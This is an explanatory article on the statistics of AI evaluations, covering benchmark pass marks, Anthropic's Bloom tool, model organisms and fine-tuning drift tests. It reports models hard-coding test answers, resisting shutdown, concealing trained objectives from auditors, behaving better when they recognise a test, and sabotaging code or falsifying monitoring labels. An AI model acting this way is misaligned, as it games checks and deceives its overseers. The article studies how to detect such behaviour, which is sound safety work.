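If the questions hardly change, neither do the scores, and the intervals become short. A method that always picked the same 100 questions would produce intervals of zero width and separate every pair of models except exact ties, even if those questions represented the full benchmark badly. A better test of a short benchmark is whether it ranks models in the same order as the full one. On ARC, EffiEval raised the share of separated pairs by 37 percentage points, but the correlation between the two rankings barely rose, from 0.865 to 0.874. On GSM8K, the correlation rose more, from 0.874 to 0.959.

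### A pass mark with three outcomes

Epstein's second rule, set out in a plan written on 10 July 2026 before the first run, compares the leading model's interval with a pass mark of 90%. Models fail if the whole interval lies below the mark and pass if it lies above. If the interval crosses the mark, the result is inconclusive and the rule calls for more questions.

This rule suits decisions about average accuracy, not single answers, because a model that passes with a true accuracy of 96% still gets one question in 25 wrong.

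In July, before GPT-6 Astra Pro was added to the test, the leading model's interval lay entirely below 90%, and the verdict was that models failed. On 7 September, after newer results had come in, Epstein raised the threshold to 95%, arguing that an error rate of one in ten is too high for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. This didn't change the latest verdict, because Astra Pro's interval of 87.1% to 96.0% contains both thresholds. Epstein applied the rule by hand because the benchmark's program gives no verdict while any result is missing, and 38 of 7,952 results are missing.

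The definition of the Wilson interval shows how many questions would settle the matter. An interval excludes a pass mark m when

n > 1.96² × m(1 − m)/(p̂ − m)²

If Astra Pro kept scoring 92.7%, its confidence interval would be entirely below 95% with about 350 questions, as Epstein also calculated. With about 475, it would also be entirely above 90%.

| Pass mark | Correct answers out of 137: fail | Cannot tell | Pass | Questions needed if the score stays at 92.7% | Verdict then |
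|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 116 or fewer | 117 to 130 | 131 or more | about 475 | Pass |
| 95% | 125 or fewer | 126 to 135 | 136 or 137 | about 350 | Fail |

Raising the pass mark from 90% to 95% could therefore reverse the eventual verdict. With enough questions, a score of 92.7% passes at 90% and fails at 95%. Epstein discloses that the project would continue if the verdict were failure, and that raising the mark made this verdict easier to reach.

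The numbers in the table are also optimistic, because they hold only if a new test gives the same score. If Astra Pro's true accuracy is 92.7%, a new test with 350 questions has only about an even chance of putting the whole interval below 95%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 790 questions, and an 80% chance of putting the whole interval above 90% would take about 890.

With 137 questions, even an excellent model rarely passes the rule at 95%. A model with a true accuracy of 98% has only a 24% chance of getting at least 136 right. The evaluator should read "cannot tell" as a result of the test's size, not as evidence that the model is borderline.

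Adding questions until the verdict becomes clear also makes a wrong verdict more likely. Suppose a model's true accuracy is exactly at the mark. A single check wrongly places it above or below the mark about 5% of the time. If the evaluator checks at five evenly spaced sample sizes and stops at the first clear verdict, the error rate rises to about 14%. Epstein acknowledges that the rule sets no maximum number of questions and does not correct for repeated checks.

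### Choosing the highest of many scores

The rule also tests whichever model scores highest, which biases that model's score upwards. Suppose 28 models all have a true accuracy of 90%. With 137 questions, each score has a standard error of 2.6 points. If the models' errors were independent, luck alone would put the highest score about two standard errors above the true accuracy on average, at roughly 95%.

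Models that answer the same questions share some of the chance variation in their scores. An easy set of questions raises all their scores without affecting which model comes first. If the correlation between models is 0.5, the bias falls from about 5.2 points to 3.6.

The bias for GPT-6 Astra Pro is probably smaller, because most of the 28 models scored too low to have a realistic chance of coming first. The next-best model, GPT-6 Astra, had one fewer correct answer. If the two are equally accurate and their results have a correlation of 0.5, choosing the higher score adds about 0.9 percentage points on average. Subtracting that from GPT-6 Astra Pro's 92.7% leaves about 126 correct answers, just above the 125 at which it would fail.

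Upward bias in the scores makes it too easy for a system to pass and too hard to show that it fails. Testing many versions of a system and releasing the one with the highest score has the same effect. The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen version again on new questions and judging it only by the new results, since luck on the first set does not carry over to the second.

### Errors in the answer keys

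A Wilson interval accounts for the limited number of questions but not for errors in marking. Epstein wrote all the questions and keys, and two other general practitioners have yet to review them independently. One key was out of date before the first run. Based on a 2017 review, it gave the minimum duration of preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever as ten years or until age 21. The Australian guideline changed the ten years to five in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer, and the program marked them wrong.

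Correcting that key raised Astra Pro's total from 126 to 127 and increased the number of questions needed for a verdict at the 95% mark from about 205 to about 350. If two answers counted as correct turned out to be wrong, the total would drop to 125 and Astra Pro would fail.

Exact matching caused a larger error. In an early version, the program rejected correct answers that were written differently from the key, such as "the entire limb" for "entire_limb". Epstein repaired two of the affected questions and then converted nine more to multiple choice, which raised every model's score by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Some of that rise may have come from the questions becoming easier, since a model can recognise the right answer in a list. The largest rise, 4.8 points, is more than the half-width of Astra Pro's interval.

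The intervals also leave out variation between runs. Epstein repeated the test for only one model, and 97.2% of its results agreed. Three Claude models ran through a different service in October, with an unrecorded prompt and other settings, so differences between them and the rest may partly reflect the service.

Even a perfectly measured score would apply only to the kind of question Epstein chose to write. Epstein favoured precise rules that are easy to get wrong, and 37% of the questions concern billing. No clinicians were tested, so it is unknown whether a doctor would reach 95%.

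The pass rule also tests a model without giving it the rules it is asked about, which may not be how a clinic uses it. Supplying the relevant text raised scores by up to 36 points, and every model then answered at least 90% of the questions in that comparison correctly. A product built on a model that fails unaided could do well if it looks up the right rule, while one built on a model that passes could give wrong answers if it retrieves an outdated rule. Epstein proposes that regulators set a minimum standard for the model and evaluate the whole product separately. Such a standard would need independently reviewed answer keys, an outside body to hold the secret questions, and a pass mark fixed before the results are known.

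## Bloom and the separation of misaligned from ordinary models

Unlike AusClinBench, tests for tendencies such as flattering users or resisting shutdown have no answer key, and nobody knows beforehand how often a given model shows these tendencies. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Bloom, an open-source tool that measures how often a model shows a behaviour the researcher specifies. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) checked the tool by comparing ordinary models with versions they had deliberately made to misbehave.

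### From a description to an elicitation rate

The researcher supplies a description of the behaviour, some settings and, optionally, example transcripts. AI models then carry out four stages. The first stage expands the description into an account of how the behaviour might appear and why it matters. The second produces scenarios meant to provoke the behaviour, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test. In the third, a model runs each scenario by playing the user and inventing the results of any software tools, adapting as the conversation develops. Each run is called a rollout, and a set of rollouts is called a suite. In the fourth, a judge model scores every transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present.

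Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score 7 or more. A lower rate is better. This cut-off treats a 6 the same as a 1, so Bloom can also report the average score. Bloom normally generates new scenarios on each run, even with unchanged settings, so a second suite samples new scenarios as well as new answers.

### Ten models with known failures

A model organism is a model that researchers have prompted or trained to show a known failure, so that they can test whether an evaluation detects it. Gupta and colleagues made ten by giving Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 standing instructions to act out a quirk, such as deferring to users who are wrong or defending the dignity of inanimate objects. The baseline was the same model without the instructions. They generated three suites of 50 rollouts for each organism and each baseline, and hid the instructions from the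 models that ran and judged the conversations.

Bloom separated the organism from its baseline for nine of the ten quirks. In a chart Anthropic published, the rate of defending objects is about 0% for the baseline and about 70% for the organism. The rate of hard-coding the answers to software tests is about 39% for the baseline and 87% for the organism.

The exception was self-promotion. With example transcripts supplied, the baseline's rate was about 65% and the organism's about 57%. If the 150 rollouts on each side were independent, this difference would have a p-value of about 0.15. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the baseline promotes itself about as often as the organism. If they are right, the metric was correct and the unprompted baseline was a poor example of acceptable behaviour.

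High baselines also mean that each of the ten quirks needs its own pass mark. In one suite, the model organism that gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback scored 7 or more in only 24% of transcripts. A pass mark low enough to reject that organism would also reject the ordinary model that hard-codes answers in 39% of rollouts.

Ten quirks are also a small sample. Even if Gupta and colleagues had drawn them at random from all possible failures, the Wilson interval for Bloom's success rate would run from 60% to 98%.

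### Reading the error bars

The error bars on Bloom's charts extend one standard deviation either side of the average of three suites. They show how much the elicitation rate varied when Gupta and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with the same settings. With 50 independent rollouts per suite, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points if the true rate is 10%, and 7 points if it is 60%. Much longer bars would suggest that some suites got more provocative scenarios than others.

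The published bars show one standard deviation, not a confidence interval. With three repetitions, a 95% interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of it, making it more than twice as long as the bars. If suite rates are roughly normal, bars of one standard deviation cover the true average about 77% of the time. Bars of one standard error cover it only 58% of the time with three measurements, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*. When two equal standard-deviation bars based on three suites each just touch, the p-value is about 0.07, so a narrow gap between them does not prove a difference at the 5% level.

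Three suites are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. At 95% confidence, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. This hardly matters when the gap is 70 points, as it is for defending objects, but it does matter for weaker quirks. The bars also don't show how much scores vary between individual transcripts.

### The judge and the simulated user

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 candidate models. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, while Anthropic's chart gives 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.27 for o4-mini. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1 runs from roughly 0.72 to 0.93. The comparison may favour the two leading judges, because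 Gupta and colleagues had refined the judging instructions in response to those models' mistakes.

A high rank correlation does not validate the cut-off at 7. A judge that scored every transcript one point higher than a human would rank them in almost the same order, but would also flag every transcript that the human scored 6. Gupta and colleagues therefore checked agreement within three bands (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 10) and found the closest agreement in the lowest and highest bands.

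The model that plays the user can matter as much as the judge. Gupta and colleagues had four models play the user in the same scenarios for three quirks. For the quirk that makes a model steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, the same organism's average score was only about 1 point above the baseline's when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about 6 points when the other models did. An evaluator who set a pass mark using Opus 4.1 and later switched to GPT-5 could falsely promote the organism.

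### A constructed example: 5 of 50 against 30 of 50

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge gives a score of 7 or more to 5 of 50 baseline transcripts and 30 of 50 transcripts from a model organism. The Wilson intervals run from 4% to 21% and from 46% to 72%, so they do not overlap. The evaluator sets the pass mark at 35%, halfway between the measured rates. A model then fails if at least 18 of its 50 transcripts score 7 or more.

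If the true rates are 10% and 60% and the rollouts are independent, the binomial distribution gives the organism a 0.018% chance of passing a new suite, or about one in 5,500. The baseline would fail less than once in a million suites. But the true rates could be closer together than the measured ones. If they were at the nearest ends of the two intervals, 21.4% and 46.2%, the organism would pass 5.5% of the time and the baseline would fail 1.3% of the time.

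Single transcripts are much harder to sort. A flagging threshold of 7 misses 40% of the organism's transcripts and flags 10% of the baseline's. These are errors if the evaluator wants to know which model produced a transcript. If the evaluator wants to find transcripts that contain the behaviour, a low score is correct whenever the organism behaved well, and measuring the error rate requires human labels.

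The suite-level figures depend on the rollouts being independent. One of Bloom's settings produces 50 rollouts from ten scenarios, each in five versions. If each scenario's five results had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the 50 rollouts would give about as much information as 17 independent ones.

The figures also apply only to these two models, and ordinary models can differ widely. In Bloom's test of self-preservation, rates in Anthropic's chart range from 7% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

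### Tests that use every score

The Mann–Whitney test compares every transcript from the organism with every transcript from the ordinary model. Its statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the organism's transcript scores higher, plus half the number of ties. Dividing U by the total number of pairs gives the AUC.

The invented example has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. When only the flags are compared, the organism ranks higher in 30 × 45 = 1,350 pairs and ties in 1,050, so U is 1,875 and the AUC is 0.75. If the models did not differ, U would average 1,250. Its standard deviation would be √(n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/12) = 145 without ties, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, but the many ties reduce it to 120. U is therefore 5.2 standard deviations above that average, which gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. Unlike the AUC, the p-value depends on the sample size.

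A permutation test measures how often random labels would produce a gap as large as the real one. The evaluator pools the 100 transcripts, reassigns the labels at random, recalculates the difference between the groups, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that match or exceed the real difference, which is about one in five million in the example. The method works for almost any statistic, including the average score or the 90th percentile, and does not require the scores to be normally distributed.

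The evaluator must shuffle whole independent units. If these are the three suites per model, the six suites can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.1, even if the rates are 0% and 100%. Four suites per model would lower this minimum to 2/70 = 0.03. To test Bloom across all ten quirks, an evaluator could swap the organism and baseline labels within each quirk. If the labels made no difference, at least nine of the ten differences would point the same way only 2.1% of the time.

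Laboratories that screen drugs use a measure that is closer to what a threshold requires. Before testing thousands of compounds, they run a test on samples that should give a strong response (positive controls) and samples that should not (negative controls). *Development of Low-Cost In-House Assays for Quantitative Detection of HBsAg, HBeAg* traces the measure, called the Z′-factor, to a 1999 paper:

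Z′ = 1 − 3(σp + σn) / |μp − μn|

Here μp and μn are the averages of the positive and negative controls, and σp and σn are their standard deviations. Z′ is the fraction of the gap between the averages that is left after subtracting three standard deviations for each control. Its maximum is 1. Laboratories usually regard values above 0.5 as excellent and values between 0 and 0.5 as acceptable. Below 0, the three-standard-deviation bands overlap, and *High-throughput assays to identify archaea-targeting nitrification inhibitors* rules out using such a test for screening.

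Since Z′ uses standard deviations instead of standard errors, collecting more cases does not raise it. For groups with equal spread, it equals 1 − 6/d, where d is the standardised difference. The earlier example with 62 cases per group had confidence intervals that did not overlap, but its d was 0.5, so its Z′ is −11. A Z′ of 0 requires a d of 6, at which a midpoint threshold misclassifies 0.135% of normally distributed cases. Screening needs this strictness because even that rate produces 135 false hits among 100,000 inactive compounds. An evaluator who flags single conversations in a busy AI service has the same problem. The standard may be stricter than necessary for one decision about one model, because a d of 4.65 gives an error rate of 1% but a Z′ of −0.29.

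The table applies Z′ to the invented example, with the pass mark still at 35%.

| Rollouts per decision | Baseline wrongly fails | Organism wrongly passes | Z′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | −3.7 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 5.5% | −0.50 |
| 20 | 0.24% | 0.65% | −0.06 |
| 50 | under 0.0001% | 0.018% | 0.33 |

Z′ rises here because each decision averages more rollouts, and it would reach 0.5 with 90 rollouts. A value obtained this way supports a threshold for suites but not for individual transcripts. Z′ is also unreliable when scores are heavily skewed or cluster at one end of the scale, and a single outlier among a few controls can change it considerably.

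### Whether the shape of the tail adds anything

Two models can have the same average score but differ in how extreme their worst outputs are. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested whether the shape of the score distribution's tail distinguishes language models beyond what the average shows. Zhou fixed the hypotheses, sample size and pass rules before the main runs. Four open models each completed 30,000 prompts from a standard toxicity test, and the Detoxify classifier scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1.

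Zhou then fitted a standard curve for extreme values to the scores above a high threshold. The curve's tail index, ξ, is 0 when extreme scores become rarer at an exponential rate, positive when they become rarer more slowly, and negative when the tail has an upper limit. To pass, two models had to be practically equal in average score and in the average of their worst tenth. Their 95% intervals for ξ also had to not overlap, and their ξ values had to differ by more than 0.10. Finally, the curve had to fit the data, and ξ had to be stable at nearby thresholds.

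None of the six pairs passed. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough in both averages to qualify for the comparison. Their values of ξ differed by 0.095, and the intervals overlapped.

On the original scale, the intervals for ξ were separate, at 0.82 to 0.99 for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.12 to 1.30 for Mistral-Nemo, but this separation was misleading. Detoxify scores cannot exceed 1, so many of Mistral-Nemo's toxic outputs scored just below that limit and the curve did not fit. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale and used a higher threshold, the curve fitted and the two intervals overlapped.

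On the new scale, the confidence intervals for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B did not overlap at one of five thresholds, where their ξ values differed by 0.139. Zhou rejected this result because Qwen's ξ changed too much at neighbouring thresholds. A researcher who looked only at that threshold would have reported a difference. An earlier pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition suggested that adding noise to one model's inputs raised ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the increase was 0.009.

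The negative result is limited because the rule detected a true difference of 0.10 at most about 46% of the time in simulations, and only one real pair was eligible. Tail shape may still matter for other models or metrics.

### Prompted, trained and natural failures

Two choices probably made Bloom's organisms easier to detect than natural failures. Gupta and colleagues directed each organism with the same description that Bloom used to look for its quirk. When they knew that Sonnet 4 already showed a quirk, they used Sonnet 3.7 instead, which tends to widen the gap between organism and baseline. A natural failure may not match anyone's description, and ordinary models may already show it to some degree.

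Trained organisms are a harder test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, by combining two ways of instilling the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model not to admit it. In scenarios written to provoke the behaviour, every organism showed it more strongly than the original model. But an AI investigator that did not know what to look for found the behaviour in only 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat, even with ten guesses per run. The best additional tool raised this to 58%.

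The success rate also depended on how the organisms were trained. Averaged over the tools, it was 51% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even these organisms may be easier to audit than models whose failures emerge more diffusely, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity.

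A model trained to misbehave can look safe on one metric and fail on another. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers during training, for example by adding unnecessary film recommendations. At first, the model revealed this objective under automated questioning. After it was trained further to conceal the objective, it almost never revealed it but continued to exploit the flaws at a similar rate. An evaluator who measured only how often the model confessed would have found almost no difference between it and a safe model.

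Training can also damage a model, and a judge may then separate it from the baseline because of the damage rather than the behaviour it was trained to show. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two organisms that each showed the intended behaviour 71% of the time, one of which lapsed into repetition in ordinary chat. An evaluator can check for the effect of damage by adding a third group of models, trained in the same way on harmless data. But damage does not always make detection easier. Wang and colleagues found that one method of reading a model's internal activity recovered the planted behaviour better from organisms that had kept more of their general ability.

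The baseline needs particular care when failures are weak. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts a training dataset as producing a behaviour only if a model trained on it scores above the upper end of the untrained model's 95% interval. This rule allows for uncertainty in the untrained model's score but not in the trained model's. If the two scores are independent and equally precise, a model whose behaviour has not changed will score above that limit about 8% of the time.

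Natural failures may also disappear in testing if a model recognises the test and behaves better. Gupta and colleagues found that newer Claude models often show such awareness. In work published in March 2026, Anthropic compared automated coding audits with real use for realism. The audits were judged more realistic in 4.6% of comparisons, and in 32.8% after the auditing model received real instructions, tool definitions and code. The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often models cheated, so recognition may not have hidden much cheating in that case.

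The most direct test would use natural failures as the failing examples. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified AI-monitoring labels and coached whistleblowers. An evaluator could collect such transcripts and count how many a metric flags. The count would probably still overstate how well the metric works, because researchers can only collect failures they have found.

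## Why overlapping intervals do not show that a fine-tuned model is unchanged

Bloom's developers compared models that they had deliberately made different, but a company that fine-tunes a model, training it further on new data, usually wants to show that the model still behaves as it did when it passed its safety tests. Small tests produce wide confidence intervals, which overlap easily even when fine-tuning has done serious damage. A company that sees the intervals from before and after fine-tuning overlap may therefore wrongly conclude that nothing has changed.

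*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test for disposition drift, which is a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests.

### Measuring drift at known doses

Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. Each fine-tuned version is a model organism for which Kaplan chose the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. The remaining answers gave correct advice. Qwen can reason in writing before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with reasoning on and off. Llama has no separate reasoning phase.

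Thirty of the test questions check whether the model declines resources or influence that its task does not require, and another 30 check whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions has six paraphrases, and each version of the model answers every paraphrase twice. A further 35 questions are harmful requests that the model should refuse. None of the questions are about medicine. Another AI model, the classifier, labels each answer as aligned or not.

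The aligned rate is the share of answers that the classifier labels aligned. Drift is a version's aligned rate minus the aligned rate of the version with no harmful training data. Both versions received the same amount of fine-tuning, so the comparison isolates the effect of the harmful content. The table shows drift on the self-interest questions, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
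|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.5 | not tested | not tested |
| 5% | −0.6 | not tested | not tested |
| 7.5% | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 95% | −9.6 | not tested | not tested |
| 99% | −13.6 | not tested | not tested |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Kaplan detected no drift in Qwen up to a dose of 75%. With reasoning off, the same 75% version was aligned 30 points less often. In another experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) reduced Qwen's drift from 21 points to 5. If a company tested the 75% version with reasoning on and later switched reasoning off to save money, it would be running a much less aligned model than the one it had approved.

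The choice of baseline can also hide damage. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points compared with the unmodified model, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and calls them exploratory. Measuring drift from the correct-advice version leaves out this drop in refusals, so a company that wants to know whether its model is still safe must also compare it with the original.

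### Null tests and positive controls

A faulty test may show no difference even when there is one. Kaplan therefore used the harmful versions as positive controls, cases with a known change that a working test should detect. With reasoning on, the test detected a drift of 12 points in the fully harmful version (95% interval 8 to 17 points).

A null test checks for the opposite error, finding a difference where none exists. It compares two sets of answers from the same version, so the true difference is zero. Kaplan did this for 40 versions. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as many as expected by chance. The interval excluded zero in one case for oversight and in none for harmful requests.

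Comparing a version with itself cannot reveal errors that arise only when different versions are compared. Kaplan ran some versions on different servers, and the unmodified Qwen's results differed by up to about 3 points between servers. The intervals for the reasoning-on results do not account for this variation.

Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), an earlier paper on making models cheaper to run, also includes a null test of the software. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and the full model accepts or replaces each token. Under the strict acceptance rule, the output has the same distribution as if the full model had written it alone, so any difference in average quality must come from chance or a fault. During development, this test exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like effects on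 quality.

In the drift study, Kaplan also measured the sources of variability in the self-interest comparisons. The models' own randomness accounted for 73 to 96% of it, and the classifier's inconsistency when it scored the same replies twice accounted for 2 to 16%. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision much more than making the classifier more consistent.

These figures do not cover the classifier's systematic errors. A tendency to miss failures makes drift look smaller, even when the same classifier scores both versions. Kaplan argues that systematic errors cancel in that case, but this is true only of errors that add the same amount to both scores. On a sample of medical answers already known to be correct or harmful, the classifier labelled every correct answer safe but caught only 77% of the harmful ones. At that rate, a true rise of 10 percentage points in harmful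 advice would appear as 7.7 points.

### Resampling whole questions

Each version answered six paraphrases of each of the 30 self-interest questions twice, giving 360 answers in total. The 12 answers to each question are not independent evidence. If fine-tuning makes a model more willing to seek extra computing power in one situation, the model will probably be more willing however the question is worded, and all 12 answers will change together.

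Kaplan therefore resampled whole questions. Each repetition draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the answers both versions gave to each chosen question and recalculates the drift. The spread of the results over 10,000 repetitions gives the confidence interval.

Correlation between answers to the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by as much as three. At a factor of three, 360 answers carry about as much information as 120 independent ones. An evaluator who ignored the correlation would get intervals 42% too narrow, and a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of about 26%.

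*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that resampling underestimates the standard error when there are few questions, so it does not fully solve the problem. For a simple average, the usual 95% interval would be about 6% too short with 30 questions and more than 20% too short with eight. A well-known evaluation by Betley and colleagues uses eight questions. Kaplan criticises it because thousands of replies to eight questions provide only eight independent units.

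### The smallest detectable drift

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that a test would find 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. It equals 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions, it is about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, which gives the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time. Llama and Qwen with reasoning off give more varied answers, so their minimums are higher, at about 6.5 to 11 points.

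Halving the smallest change a test can reliably detect takes four times as many questions. Detecting a drift of 5 points in the more variable models would take 50 to 140 questions. The 35 harmful requests can reliably reveal only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, so a model could start complying with one more harmful request in ten and still appear unchanged.

Rare failures require even more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

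### Short intervals and false separation

Besides the error from correlated questions, ordinary intervals leave out the effects of prompt wording, the choice of judge model and the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is. Messing (2026) measured these effects in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Across Messing's test cases, the usual standard errors were 40 to 60% smaller than the corrected ones.

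Errors of this size make intervals separate when they should not. Suppose two models have equal true averages and independent, equally large measurement errors. With correct standard errors, their 95% intervals would separate in 0.56% of comparisons. With standard errors 40% too small, they would separate in about 10%, and with standard errors 60% too small, about 27%. The rate is lower if the models share prompts and a judge, because some of the omitted error then affects both scores equally.

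Messing found a real case in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well AI agents complete tasks on a computer. The published intervals reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard. Messing's corrected intervals also account for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to the computer, and they overlap for all 16 pairs.

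Collecting more data can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the true value, because the interval shrinks around a result that depends on one judge and one prompt. In Messing's simulation based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of AI answers, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time at 2,000 matches.

Kaplan's noise figures of 2 to 16% measure only how often one classifier disagrees with itself, so they omit disagreement between judges. In Messing's results, three judges classified 141 AI responses as safe or unsafe, and their disagreement about which responses were safe accounted for 44% of the variance.

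### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

To show that a model has not changed by an important amount, the evaluator must first define the smallest change that would matter. In an equivalence test, this is the margin, m. The usual method is called two one-sided tests, and *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the margin in advance.

Let D be the measured change, with negative values meaning deterioration, and SE its standard error. The evaluator can rule out a deterioration of m or more, at the 5% level, when

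(D + m)/SE > 1.645

and an improvement of m or more when

(m − D)/SE > 1.645

If both conditions hold, the two versions are equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test has a 5% error rate.

A non-inferiority test checks only for deterioration, so it suits an evaluator who would welcome a safer model. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?* gives the example of a team that accepts up to 50 milliseconds of extra page-load time. If the confidence interval for the increase runs from 5 to 35 milliseconds, the new version passes. An interval of 5 to 65 is inconclusive, because the true increase could be above or below the limit.

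The table shows equivalence tests for five of Kaplan's self-interest comparisons. None of the comparisons found a statistically significant drift. The last column gives the smallest margin within which the data support equivalence.

| Comparison | Drift (points) | 90% interval | Smallest margin supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful against 0% | −1.2 | −2.9 to 0.9 | 2.9 |
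| The same, from a second training run | −2.3 | −4.3 to 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama, prudent financial advice against correct medical advice | −1.4 | −6.4 to 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama, correct medical advice against unmodified | −2.2 | −8.6 to 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful against 0% | −4.7 | −9.2 to 0.3 | 9.2 |

With a margin of 5 points, only the two comparisons with reasoning on show equivalence. Even those results are less certain than they look because they don't account for variation between servers. A server difference of 3 points in the wrong direction would increase the possible deterioration in the top row from 2.9 points to 5.9, which exceeds the margin.

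Standard errors that are too small also make a non-inferiority test unreliable. If the true deterioration equals the margin, the test should pass the model 5% of the time. If the standard errors are 40 to 60% too small, the model would pass 16 to 26% of the time.

### Overlapping intervals with harm still possible

In the bottom row of the table, the aligned rate fell by about 4.7 points, from 87.8% to about 83.1%. The minimum detectable drift for this comparison was 8.0 points, so the standard error of the difference was 8.0/2.8, or about 2.9 points. Kaplan does not report a separate interval for each version's aligned rate, but the two 95% intervals must overlap, because they could separate only if the rates differed by at least 1.96 standard errors of the difference, which is 5.6 points.

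The data are compatible with a drop of up to 9.2 points, or 92 fewer aligned answers per thousand, although an evaluator using the overlap rule would find no change. A non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin gives (−4.7 + 5)/2.9 ≈ 0.1, far below the 1.645 required to rule out a 5-point drop.

Other results suggest the model had changed. The same version gave harmful answers to 8% of a separate set of medical questions, while the version trained only on correct advice gave none. Drift on the self-interest questions also grew steadily at higher doses.

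More questions would give a clearer answer. A non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin would need about 40 to 110 questions to have an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model, depending on how variable the model is. If the model had deteriorated by 2 points, the test would need about 110 to 310.

### A significant difference within the margin

Kaplan's earlier paper reports the opposite result. An AI judge rated answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale, and Kaplan fixed an equivalence margin of 0.3 points before the run. With speculative decoding, Llama's average rating fell by 0.14 points. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.27 to −0.01, so the fall is statistically significant. The 90% interval, about −0.25 to −0.03, lies entirely within the margin, so the two versions also count as equivalent. Both results can hold because the average rating probably fell, but by less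 than Kaplan had decided would matter.

However, the rating fell by more than the average on the 40 hardest problems. It dropped by 0.46 points there, with a 95% interval of −0.81 to −0.11, which extends well beyond the margin. Speculative decoding should not affect quality, so the fall also suggested a possible software fault, but Kaplan did not find the cause. An evaluator who looked only at the overall equivalence result would have missed both the larger fall and the possible fault.

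### Who chooses the margin

No statistical formula can determine the margin, which is the largest deterioration that counts as acceptable. In AI testing, the person who chooses it is often the researcher or developer who wants the model to pass, and the choice can change the result. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, compares models' scores in English and Korean with a margin of 10 percentage points. All 12 models tested for equivalence pass, although four of them show significant differences of up to 4.8 points. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tests ten pairs of model designs at several margins. Five pairs are equivalent at a margin of 0.02 on the paper's error measure, and all ten are at 0.03.

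When the margin is chosen also matters. *PRISM* (2026) tests a margin of 7 percentage points that a reviewer suggested after the results were known, and labels the analysis exploratory for that reason. In the drift study, Kaplan treated changes of under 5 points as "no effect" during planning but did not formally fix that margin before measuring. Kaplan also reports the smallest margin the data support, which lets readers apply their own standard.

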